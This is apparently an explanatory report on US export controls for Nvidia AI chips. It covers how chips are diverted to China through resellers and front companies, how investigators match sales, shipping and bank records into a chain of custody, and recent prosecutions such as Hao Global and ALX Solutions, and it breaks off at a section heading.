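# Tracing AI accelerators through diversion and reseller sales records, and what amnesty for traders could reveal

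## What are export-controlled AI accelerators, and how are they sold?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are made by the American company Nvidia and include the H100, H200 and B200. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful of these chips to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse applications. Chinese buyers have still obtained some of them through chains of distributors, resellers and shell companies (companies with little or no real business that hide who is buying or selling). Export lawyers use the term diversion for sending goods to a destination, user or use other than the one the rules allow. Each sale leaves records with both the buyer and the seller, and investigators link these records to reconstruct a chip's route. Traders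 hold many of the records, so an amnesty, meaning a general promise not to punish traders who hand them over, might reveal routes that nobody outside the trade can see. No government is known to have offered chip traders an amnesty of this kind.

### The chip and the server

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting working space. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so a slow link between chips can waste most of their speed. Nvidia usually mounts eight chips on one board and joins them with NVLink, its own fast connection. Server makers then add ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies. The finished server weighs over a hundred kilograms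 and draws around ten kilowatts. Nvidia also sells bigger units, with 72 chips in a rack, but the smuggling cases usually involve the eight-chip server. Its chips travel together under the server's serial number until someone takes the machine apart.

Because the chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100. A simple way to convert is with the US government's measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. A B200 scores about 36,000, or roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. The conversion leaves out memory, so it rates an H200 equal to an H100 although the H200 has much more memory, and it considerably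 understates how well the H20 runs trained models.

### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered certain advanced chips and the computers that contain them, so a server with such a chip inside also needs a licence. A chip fell under the rule if it reached both a threshold for processing and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which was under the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

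The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The rule dropped link speed as a test and used total processing performance and performance density (performance divided by chip area). It also required licences for exports to a longer list of countries, with a presumption of approval for most of them and a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now counted as Chinese wherever it took delivery. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the longer list, so a firm there could still buy H100s without a licence, provided it had no Chinese parent and the chips were not going on to China.

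Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a modified H100 with fast memory and fewer cores. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, by August the government had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Nvidia reported that some Chinese customers had received licences in the preceding weeks but that it had shipped nothing under them. Chinese officials had meanwhile raised security concerns about the chip.

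The far broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted every country into three tiers for licensing. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case on exports to China of chips up to the level of the H200. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which excludes the B200. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The easier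 policy applies only to exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes denial if a reseller in Singapore wants to send an H200 on to Shenzhen.

The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so one Malaysian firm selling a server to another may now need a US licence.

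The same rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals were mostly legal before the rule, because BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A licence is now required once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100-equivalents, or 95 eight-chip servers.

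These dates affect what a chip's location can prove. An H800 in Shenzhen may have arrived legally in the summer of 2023, and an H200 there may have come under a 2026 licence. A B200 there is much harder to explain innocently. The dates also matter for sales between intermediaries. A Singapore distributor's sale of servers to a Malaysian reseller in 2025 broke no US rule if no Chinese owner was involved and there was no sign that the goods would be sent on. The same sale without a licence would be an offence today.

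### From Nvidia to the end customer

Nvidia sells directly to fairly few buyers. In its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July 2026, it lists its direct customers as board and server makers, distributors, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations). Five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money it was owed.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the main routes from Nvidia to end customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest go through distributors. Only a few distributors are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and these rarely sell to end customers directly. They supply resellers, which buy chips or servers and sell them on. There are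 a great many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world.

On the longest of these routes, Nvidia might sell the eight-chip board to a server builder, which assembles the machine and sells it to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the company that will use it or to another reseller. Each firm knows its own supplier and customer. It may also hold an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what, but it relies on what its customer wrote for information about any later buyer.

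A chipmaker can therefore lose track of its chips soon after the first sale. When Nvidia sells to a cloud company that runs its own data centres, it knows the user. When it sells to a server builder, it has an invoice for that sale but learns about later buyers only through voluntary reports or support requests. Once a small reseller is involved, Nvidia may have no dealings with either party to the sale. Companies further down the chain don't know its full history either. The reseller may never have seen the builder's paperwork, and the builder may not know that the reseller exists.

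Even the first invoice can mislead about where chips end up. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers with invoices in Singapore had risen 80% in a year, to $10.1 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia explained in its stock filing that the goods behind such revenue are "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data centre revenue billed there. A buyer can be based in one country and billed in another, while the server ends up in a third, and the revenue table gives only the billing address.

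### Who answers for a resale

US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. As US agencies put it in guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, "the law follows the goods". The rules also apply to many chips that were never in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. The regulations cover export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. A Malaysian reseller who sends a server on to China without a licence is therefore breaking US law, even if he has never dealt with an American.

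Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller later does only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. The regulations define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does. They include awareness of a high probability, and they allow an agency to infer knowledge when a seller has deliberately avoided the facts. Warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, require the seller to ask questions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* gives examples such as a customer with no history of using such equipment, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, and payment from a company not named on the shipping papers.

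A seller who asks where the servers are going, gets a plausible answer and has no reason to doubt it is fairly safe legally, even if the servers turn up in China a month later. The Congressional Research Service counts this among the limits of the controls, and some members of Congress have criticised Nvidia for not doing more about sales through third countries. Invoices and shipping papers can show an investigator where a server went, but proving that an earlier seller knew where it was going usually takes other evidence, such as messages between the parties or a witness.

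The regulations also forbid anyone to buy, sell, store, finance or service a controlled item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A trader who bought a diverted server in good faith and then learned its history cannot simply resell it. This could matter a good deal to an amnesty, because people who had no part in the original diversion may still have violations of their own to report.

These controls are harder to enforce abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm on its own, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless its government cooperates. Enforcement is hardest in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Selling a controlled chip there is generally legal under Chinese law, although a trader who deceived customs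 when importing it may face penalties for that. A dealer in Shenzhen who never travels abroad therefore has little to fear from BIS and little reason to seek amnesty from it.

### Amnesty, leniency, immunity and self-disclosure

Governments have several ways of forgiving people who come forward. An amnesty is a general promise not to punish a class of past offences. It is usually open for a limited time, and often requires offenders to disclose what they did. Leniency is a reduced penalty for an offender who reports and cooperates. The authority settles it case by case or by the order in which offenders come forward, as many competition authorities do with members of a price-fixing cartel. Immunity is a binding promise to one person that limits either his prosecution or how prosecutors may use what he tells them. In voluntary self-disclosure, an offender reports his own violation before the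 authorities find it, in return for a lighter penalty.

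## Which records does a sale leave, and how are they joined into a chain of custody?

In recent smuggling cases, investigators traced the chips months or years later from shipping and payment records. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites this to argue for building chips that certify their own location by radio. Without such a feature, investigators have to piece together a chain of custody (the documented sequence of holders from the maker to the present owner) from paperwork that each company produced for its own reasons.

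### The records and their holders

An ordinary sale of servers leaves most of the records below. The last column gives the usual way for US investigators to get them.

| Record | Usual holders | What it shows | How US investigators get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders and invoices | Both sides of each sale | Who agreed to buy what, when and at what price | Request or subpoena in the US; cooperation of the company or its government abroad |
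| Lists of serial numbers | Chipmaker, server builder, some resellers | Which machine went to which buyer | As for invoices |
| End-user statements | The buyer and the seller who asked for one | What the buyer promised | As for invoices |
| Export filings | US government, exporter | Declared goods, value, recipient and destination | The government already has them |
| Bills of lading (sea) and air waybills | Carrier, freight forwarder, sender, recipient | That cargo of a certain weight moved between two places | Request or subpoena, if the carrier does business in the US |
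| Warehouse intake logs | Warehouse or data centre | What arrived, and when | Usually cooperation abroad |
| Bank transfers | The banks of both sides, and any bank in between | Who paid whom, and how much | Subpoena to a US bank; legal assistance from abroad |
| Warranty and repair claims | Server builder, chipmaker | Who had a certain machine later on | Request or subpoena |
| Messages between traders | The traders' phones, messaging companies | What people knew and intended | Search warrant, seized phone or a trader who cooperates |

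Serial numbers are the most useful of these because they identify a single machine. Every Nvidia chip has one on a bar code label, according to NVIDIA's (2023) guide to locating them, and the owner can also read it from a running chip with a one-line command. Many servers have a small separate computer for remote management, which may also list the chips' serial numbers. Each server has its own serial number, and if the builder recorded which eight chips it put into that server, investigators can still follow the chips after someone takes the server apart.

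On some newer servers the same readout includes the production date, which can settle questions that the model name leaves open. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China without a licence until 23 October 2023. According to the company's stock-market filing, the US government applied the new licence requirement to the chip that day, ahead of the rule's general start date in November. An H800 found in Shenzhen could therefore have been sold legally, but one produced in 2024 is hard to account for.

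Labels are easy to copy, though. In December 2024 Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, relayed a report by The Information that some buyers had duplicated the serial numbers of their Super Micro servers. Five people involved in smuggling said they had so far got through the company's inspections undetected. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case have since alleged a similar scheme, in which inspectors were meant to find dummy servers with genuine-looking labels. A number that an inspector reads from a running chip is better evidence than a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald recommend going further where it matters, by having the powered-on chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it.

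An end-user statement proves only that somebody made a promise, but it ties a named person to an address and a date. If the servers never reached that address, the investigator has a false statement to ask about. The statement is also an honest seller's main evidence that they had no reason to suspect anything.

Export filings are more reliable on dates and quantities. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details through the Automated Export System. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can search these filings, but the public can't. The filings have two big gaps. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never leaves the United States, so nobody files anything in the system. And the filing gives the destination that the exporter declared, which in a diversion case is usually not where the goods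 end up.

The November 2026 rule partly fills these gaps for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A lawful resale in Malaysia should now leave either a licence or, if the end user belongs to a US-headquartered company, a report to BIS. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file that report. If neither record exists, investigators can show a violation without proving where the servers went next.

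Carriers rarely open the crates, so a waybill that lists "computer parts" is weak evidence of what was inside. The weight is better evidence, since airlines charge by it and need it to load the aircraft safely. A hundred servers with eight chips each weigh more than ten tonnes, which is hard to declare as a few boxes of cables.

Payments are hard to hide for a similar reason. A large order costs tens of millions of dollars, and few sellers would accept that in cash. When two Asian companies settle in dollars, the transfer usually passes through a bank in the United States. A US subpoena can then obtain a record of the payment, even if neither company has done business in the country. The record shows the payer's name and the amount but seldom what the money was for.

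Unlike the other records on the list, warranty and repair claims arise after the sale, so they can show where a chip was a year or two later. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the owner of 1,280 diverted chips would have to replace about six a year. Some owners may return faulty chips through a middleman, which would give the maker a serial number and a name. Others will use an independent repair shop or throw the chips away, so a lack of claims proves little.

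Messages matter most for deciding guilt, because an earlier seller's liability depends on what it knew. Wccftech's *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers* describes a text message from a broker to a Super Micro executive, which is part of the allegation that the executive knew about the violations. Messages like this often exist only on the phones of the people who wrote them.

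### Who has to keep the records, and who can demand them

BIS's *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the export regulations, covers exports from the United States and any known reexport, transfer, transshipment or diversion of the goods afterwards. The records that must be kept include correspondence, contracts, notes, account books and financial records. The duty also covers negotiations, so a reseller must keep its emails about a deal as well as the final invoice.

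The recordkeeping duty mostly requires companies to keep records they have "made or obtained", and seldom requires them to create new ones. Exporters of firearms have to keep the serial number, make, model and calibre of each gun, but no similar rule covers AI chips, so a reseller who never writes down a chip's serial number breaks no rule. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general requirements don't include inventory logs either. BIS does require these logs from data centres it has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme, and those data centres also have to report twice a year. A few types of document are exempt from the duty, including warranty certificates, inspection certificates and sales summaries.

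Inside the United States, BIS first asks for the records. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a district court to enforce it. In criminal cases, prosecutors can also use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. A letter from a member of Congress is much weaker, because a single member cannot compel an answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said publicly that there is no evidence of AI chip diversion. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company what records supported this and whether its audit committee had reviewed how it monitors products after sale. Nvidia's own files could be consistent with Huang's statement and still contain no record of a resale two steps later.

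Foreign companies required to keep records must also produce them when BIS asks, but the regulation mentions no subpoena for these companies. BIS can make it harder for an uncooperative company to buy American goods, though this threatens a shell company set up for a few deals much less than a distributor with a long-term business. Otherwise, US investigators need help from the foreign government.

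### When the first records may disappear

Exporters bound by the rule must keep their records for five years from the latest of several events: the export from the United States, any known reexport, transfer or diversion of the item, and the end of the transaction. A company that exported A100s in October 2022, when the controls began, completed the deal at once and heard nothing more about the chips may therefore destroy its records in October 2027. Until then, every exporter bound by the rule should still have its files on every sale since the controls began.

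Because the retention rule counts only known re-exports, it requires the longest retention from exporters who knew about a diversion, and they are probably the least likely to comply. If an exporter sold a server to a Singapore company in November 2022 and learned that the buyer had sent it on to China in March 2024, it must keep the records until March 2029. An exporter that made the same sale but never learned of the re-export may destroy its records in November 2027.

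Once any government agency has asked a company for particular records, even informally, the company may not destroy them without written permission. This rule also covers records already more than five years old. BIS could therefore preserve much of the evidence on the earliest sales by writing to the exporters before October 2027 to request their records, but it would need to know which exporters to write to.

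A separate Census Bureau rule requires all parties to an export, including the owners and operators of carriers, to keep shipping documents for five years from the date of export (CustomsMobile, *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*). Discovering a diversion doesn't restart this period, but a longer requirement from another agency takes precedence. The Treasury's sanctions office has extended the period to ten years for transactions that involve US sanctions, according to an article for exporters by Ford, a trade consultant. Most chip sales to China don't fall under the ten-year rule, because the typical buyer is subject to export controls and not to Treasury sanctions.

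The five-year retention period comes from the regulation as it stood in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November 2026 rule amends Part 762, but it mentions no change to retention in its summary of the rule.

### Matching the records

Investigators can start a trace from either end of the chain of custody. If a server turns up in China, they read the serial number and ask its builder to identify the buyer. If they suspect a reseller, they start from the supplier's invoices and work forward. The procedure is much the same either way.

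1. Enter every transfer in one table, with its date, seller, buyer, model, quantity, price, any serial numbers and the document it came from.
2. Link entries by serial number. If the same number appears on the builder's packing list, the distributor's delivery note and the data centre's intake log, the three documents are about the same machine (or someone has copied the number).
3. Where no serial numbers survive, link entries by quantity, date, price and party. A sale of 40 servers on 3 March fits an arrival of 40 servers of the same model on 9 March at the buyer's address, and a bank transfer for the invoiced amount strengthens the match.
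4. For each holder, compare what came in with what went out.

The third step is much weaker than the second. Servers of the same model are interchangeable, so two records can match on quantity and still refer to different machines. Resellers also split and combine orders, so a hundred servers may go out as sixty and forty, or together with thirty from another supplier. A match is stronger evidence when fewer other transactions would fit equally well. The quantity and price nearly identify a sale of 37 servers at $311,450 each, while a sale of ten at the usual price could match any of a dozen deals.

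The last step doesn't depend on identifying individual machines. For each holder, it uses a simple balance:

unexplained servers = opening stock + purchases − confirmed sales − returns and scrap − stock on hand

A sale is "confirmed" if the buyer's records also show it. In a similar check, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, summarised in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A customer that had bought 100 servers but could show only 60 would have had to explain the other 40.

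### An invented example

Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian reseller buys 200 eight-chip servers from a distributor at $300,000 each. The end-user statement names a local data-centre company as the customer for all 200, but that company's intake log lists only 40. The log does not account for the other 160 servers, which contain 1,280 chips.

There may be innocent reasons. The log could be incomplete, some servers could still be in the warehouse, or the customer could have cut its order and the reseller found another lawful buyer. The investigators ask for a stock count of the warehouse, which shows 20 servers still there, and check the builder's returns, which include 4 faulty ones. That leaves 136 servers, or 1,088 chips, unaccounted for.

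Next they look at the payments. The reseller paid the distributor $60 million. The data-centre company paid the reseller $12.4 million, which is the price of 40 servers at $310,000 each, not 200. A Hong Kong trading company that appears nowhere in the sales paperwork sent the reseller $48.96 million, which is exactly $360,000 for each of 136 servers. Air waybills from the following two weeks show 17 tonnes of "computer parts" going from the reseller's warehouse to Hong Kong, which would be 125 kilograms for each of the 136 servers.

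None of these records proves much alone. The payment could be for something else, and nobody opened the crates. But an innocent explanation has to account for the missing stock, the payment and the freight together, and for why all three fit the same number of servers. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the crates contained the servers, the reseller needed a licence to send them there.

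The records end in Hong Kong, and the trading company may have sold the servers to one buyer on the mainland or to ten. A repair claim with one of the missing serial numbers might identify an owner. It would probably take messages or a witness to establish whether the distributor suspected anything, or whether the data-centre company knew that the reseller had used its name for 200 servers.

### Why both sides' records are harder to falsify

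The reseller in the example could have written anything in its own books, including a sale of 200 servers to the data-centre company. The false entry was exposed because the customer had its own log and bank account.

Falsifying a sale on both sides takes more work. The two companies have to agree on the date, quantity, price and serial numbers, and the banks and the carrier hold further copies that neither company can edit. If the data-centre company agrees to say that all 200 servers arrived, it later has to show 200 servers to anyone who comes to count them. Otherwise it has to invent a buyer for the missing 160, who must then account for them. Each added company gives investigators another set of books to check and another person who might talk.

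Comparing the buyer's records with the seller's works well only if the two are independent. Tax authorities make a similar comparison for value-added tax, where a business buyer wants to report a purchase because it reduces its tax, even if the seller would rather hide the sale. But the two sides of a diversion want investigators to believe the same false story. One person may even control both companies, in which case their matching books are no better evidence than a single set. Investigators therefore learn most by comparing a suspect's records with those of someone who gains nothing from the fraud, such as a bank, an airline or an honest supplier.

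If one participant stops cooperating, the agreed story becomes very hard to maintain. For example, if the reseller hands over its real invoices and messages, investigators learn what the trading company's books should contain and get names, dates and account numbers for their requests to banks and carriers. One trader's disclosure can therefore make other people's records useful, including some that investigators already had but could not interpret. The disclosure needs the same checks as any other one-sided record, because a trader who comes forward has reasons to play down his own part.

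### Tracing random samples

All of this depends on investigators having a suspect. Avellar and Grunewald propose a routine check that doesn't need one, in which an auditor picks exported chips at random and traces each one through its documents, from the manufacturer to the data centre where it is supposed to be. They take the idea from certification schemes for sustainable commodities, which follow goods through every company in a supply chain.

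The auditor would first compare the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement to see whether they give the same parties, quantities and destination. The auditor would then check the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving report to see whether the goods moved as declared. BIS, the exporter's own compliance staff or an independent auditor could do the work, and language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the authority to conduct such reviews, though Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. No system exists yet for accrediting outside auditors.

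A random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *p* of all chips has gone astray, one random trace misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent traces all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one diverted chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of chips are diverted, 59 traces give about a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. The same chance takes 299 traces if 1% are diverted, and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 59 traces work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand.

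But the auditor has to pick individual chips from the whole list. Picking 59 customers at random and checking one chip from each would be a much worse test, because diverted chips tend to come in large lots, and a few resellers out of several hundred might account for all of them.

The sample also needs a list to draw from. Nvidia should know the serial numbers of the chips it has made, but no public authority keeps a register of who owns them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agreement on chips that starts with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then adds chain-of-custody checks and random audits. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS set up a central registry, as part of a separate proposal for owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection. They doubt that the registry could cover every resale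 abroad, since that would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments.

Finding one diverted chip shows that diversion happens but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. If 3 of the 59 traces lead to diverted chips, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. If none do, the true share could still be close to 5%.

Forgery is a more serious difficulty. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a diverted chip from its documents. If the auditor detects false papers only with probability *d*, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With 5% diversion again, and an auditor who detects one set of forged papers in five, 59 traces succeed only about 45% of the time, and it takes 299 to get back to 95%. If the auditor never detects the forgeries, no number of traces will help. Spending money on checking each chip more thoroughly, for instance by getting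 the carrier's copy directly from the carrier, may therefore do more good than spending it on a larger sample.

Some traces will stop early because a reseller has closed down or refuses to show its books, and the auditor then can't tell whether the chip is where it should be. If 20 of the 59 traces end like this, the other 39 can't support the same conclusion as 59 completed traces would, particularly because companies with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

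Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "Low" in effectiveness, meaning that a moderately well-funded adversary could defeat the method if it were used alone. They rate on-site inspections and random return requests "High". These ratings are untested judgements, but the reasons are convincing, since people can forge documents and companies can hide who owns them. Because resales abroad are hard to follow, the two researchers would limit the checks to confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers. The checks would therefore miss a Malaysian reseller that bought chips from an honest American seller and sent them to China.

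## What did the records show in the cases built on front companies?

A front company buys goods in its own name for someone who can't buy them openly. Some fronts are shell companies, while others also run a real business. Four US prosecutions of such companies became public between August 2025 and October 2026: ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, Janford Realtor in Tampa, and Hao Global near Houston. All four allegedly exported from the United States, so investigators could use export filings, American bank records and search warrants.

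The court papers vary in how much they prove. In a criminal complaint, an agent swears to enough evidence to justify an arrest. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, because the defendant admits the facts behind it. Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty, but the claims against the other defendants in this section are allegations.

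### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024. He then began using it to buy controlled chips, working from a vacant office suite in the Houston suburb of Sugar Land, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. The company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s from a North Carolina supplier for $160,815,000, as Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports from the court documents.

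End-user statements contained false promises that the chips would stay in the United States. Hsu also posed as a reseller with customers in Malaysia and Thailand, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on the plea agreement and investigators' affidavits.

The payments contradicted that story. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney explained that Hao Global had almost no assets of its own. It had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with links to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. Some of the money had first passed through Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore. An American customer would have had no obvious reason to pay that way.

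The freight papers also falsely described the chips as adapters or computer servers, and Hsu falsified bills of lading. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta seized a shipment of chip boards with the wrong description on its papers. The investigation was probably already under way, because Click2Houston described it in December 2025 as a year long, which would put its start about two months before the seizure.

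Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department says they and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of chips. Investigators think that about $50 million worth reached China and that they stopped about $100 million more.

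The payments to the supplier support the same conclusion. Covering Katy reports that Hao Global paid it $53 million, which would buy roughly 2,300 chips at the order's average price of about $22,900 each. The $50 million worth of chips that reached China would be about 2,200. Both counts are estimates, since an H200 costs more than an H100 and the mix of chips that left the country is unclear. But press reports that Hsu smuggled 7,000 chips are probably too high by a factor of three.

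Three easily confused sums in this case each come to about $50 million: the money that Hao Global received by wire, the value of the chips that reached China, and the value of the chips and cash that the government seized in the whole operation.

The plea establishes that chips went to mainland China and Hong Kong, but the public account of Hao Global's shipments doesn't trace them to a data centre. KEDT notes that prosecutors declined to speculate about what the users were doing with the chips. Hsu got business leads from Chinese companies that wanted chips, so he can presumably name some of the buyers, or at least the people who claimed to represent them.

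The department didn't accuse his supplier of anything in its announcement. A customer that had been inactive for a decade and then wanted $160 million worth of chips might look like an obvious warning sign, but that alone wouldn't prove that the supplier knew where the chips were going.

### The relabelled chips in New Jersey

The same investigation, which the government calls Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other men. Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York. Benlin Yuan ran a Virginia company that belongs to a large IT group in Beijing.

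According to the Department of Justice, their alleged partners got Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. At several American warehouses, Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that read SANDKYAN, the name of a company that does not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

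CyberScoop reports that an undercover agent saw workers changing the labels at a warehouse in New Jersey. One worker told investigators that Gong had given the instructions in an encrypted group chat and that the pay was in cash. The worker's statement fits what the agent saw, and agents can keep the labels as evidence. Together, these strongly suggest that someone was hiding what the boxes contained, but they don't show where the boxes went.

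Most of the evidence described against Yuan concerns what he said. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for the Hong Kong logistics company and agreed that they should be told not to mention China. After US authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed with others what story might get it released. If proven, these conversations would show that he knew the chips' true destination.

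The number of these chips that came from Hao Global is harder to establish. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) links Gong and Yuan to the full $160 million, but the Department of Justice attributes that sum to "Hsu and others" and alleges that the two men "also independently conspired" with employees of the logistics company and of a Chinese AI company. The cover sheet of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates his alleged offences from 1 November 2023, eleven months before Hao Global started buying. Some of the chips in his warehouses may therefore have come from other buyers.

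Court papers have since identified the Chinese company that tried to acquire many of the ring's chips, according to The Wire China. The original announcement had mentioned a Chinese AI company without naming it. But the company may not have received the chips it tried to buy, and it may not have been the only customer.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Their trial was due to begin in Houston on 15 June 2026, but a dispute about US policy delayed it. On the day prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump had said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that records of his dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent, and the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. He then withdrew the order and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand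 for White House Records* (2026). His chambers gave no new date.

Prosecutors answer that the alleged exports had no licence when they took place, and the easier policy of January 2026 doesn't change that. But a jury may find it harder to see the harm in selling a chip that the government has since decided to allow.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the company was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls. The complaint alleges that the two exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, and other technology to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The published summary of the complaint does not include the number of chips.

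Export and business records showed at least 21 shipments whose declared recipients were shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. None of these recipients had paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024.

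The lack of payments from the freight forwarders proves little alone, because a forwarder handles other people's goods and wouldn't normally pay for them. But if the forwarders weren't the customers, someone else was, and the only known payers were in China and Hong Kong. One such payment could have an innocent explanation, such as a Chinese parent company paying for its subsidiary's equipment in Singapore. That explanation would be harder to believe for 21 shipments, particularly if no such subsidiary ever received anything.

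The complaint also describes a falsely labelled shipment from December 2024. It contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and ALX had never applied for one. Agents then searched the company's office and seized both owners' phones. They allegedly found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to get round US law.

Export filings can place a shipment in Malaysia, and bank records can place the payer in China, but neither shows that the chips went on to China. Investigators could infer that from the payments, but if the messages are as prosecutors describe them, the owners discussed the route themselves. The published summary leaves out who the Chinese payers were and whether they used the chips or resold them, so the public can trace the sales only as far as the forwarders and a set of bank accounts.

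### Janford Realtor

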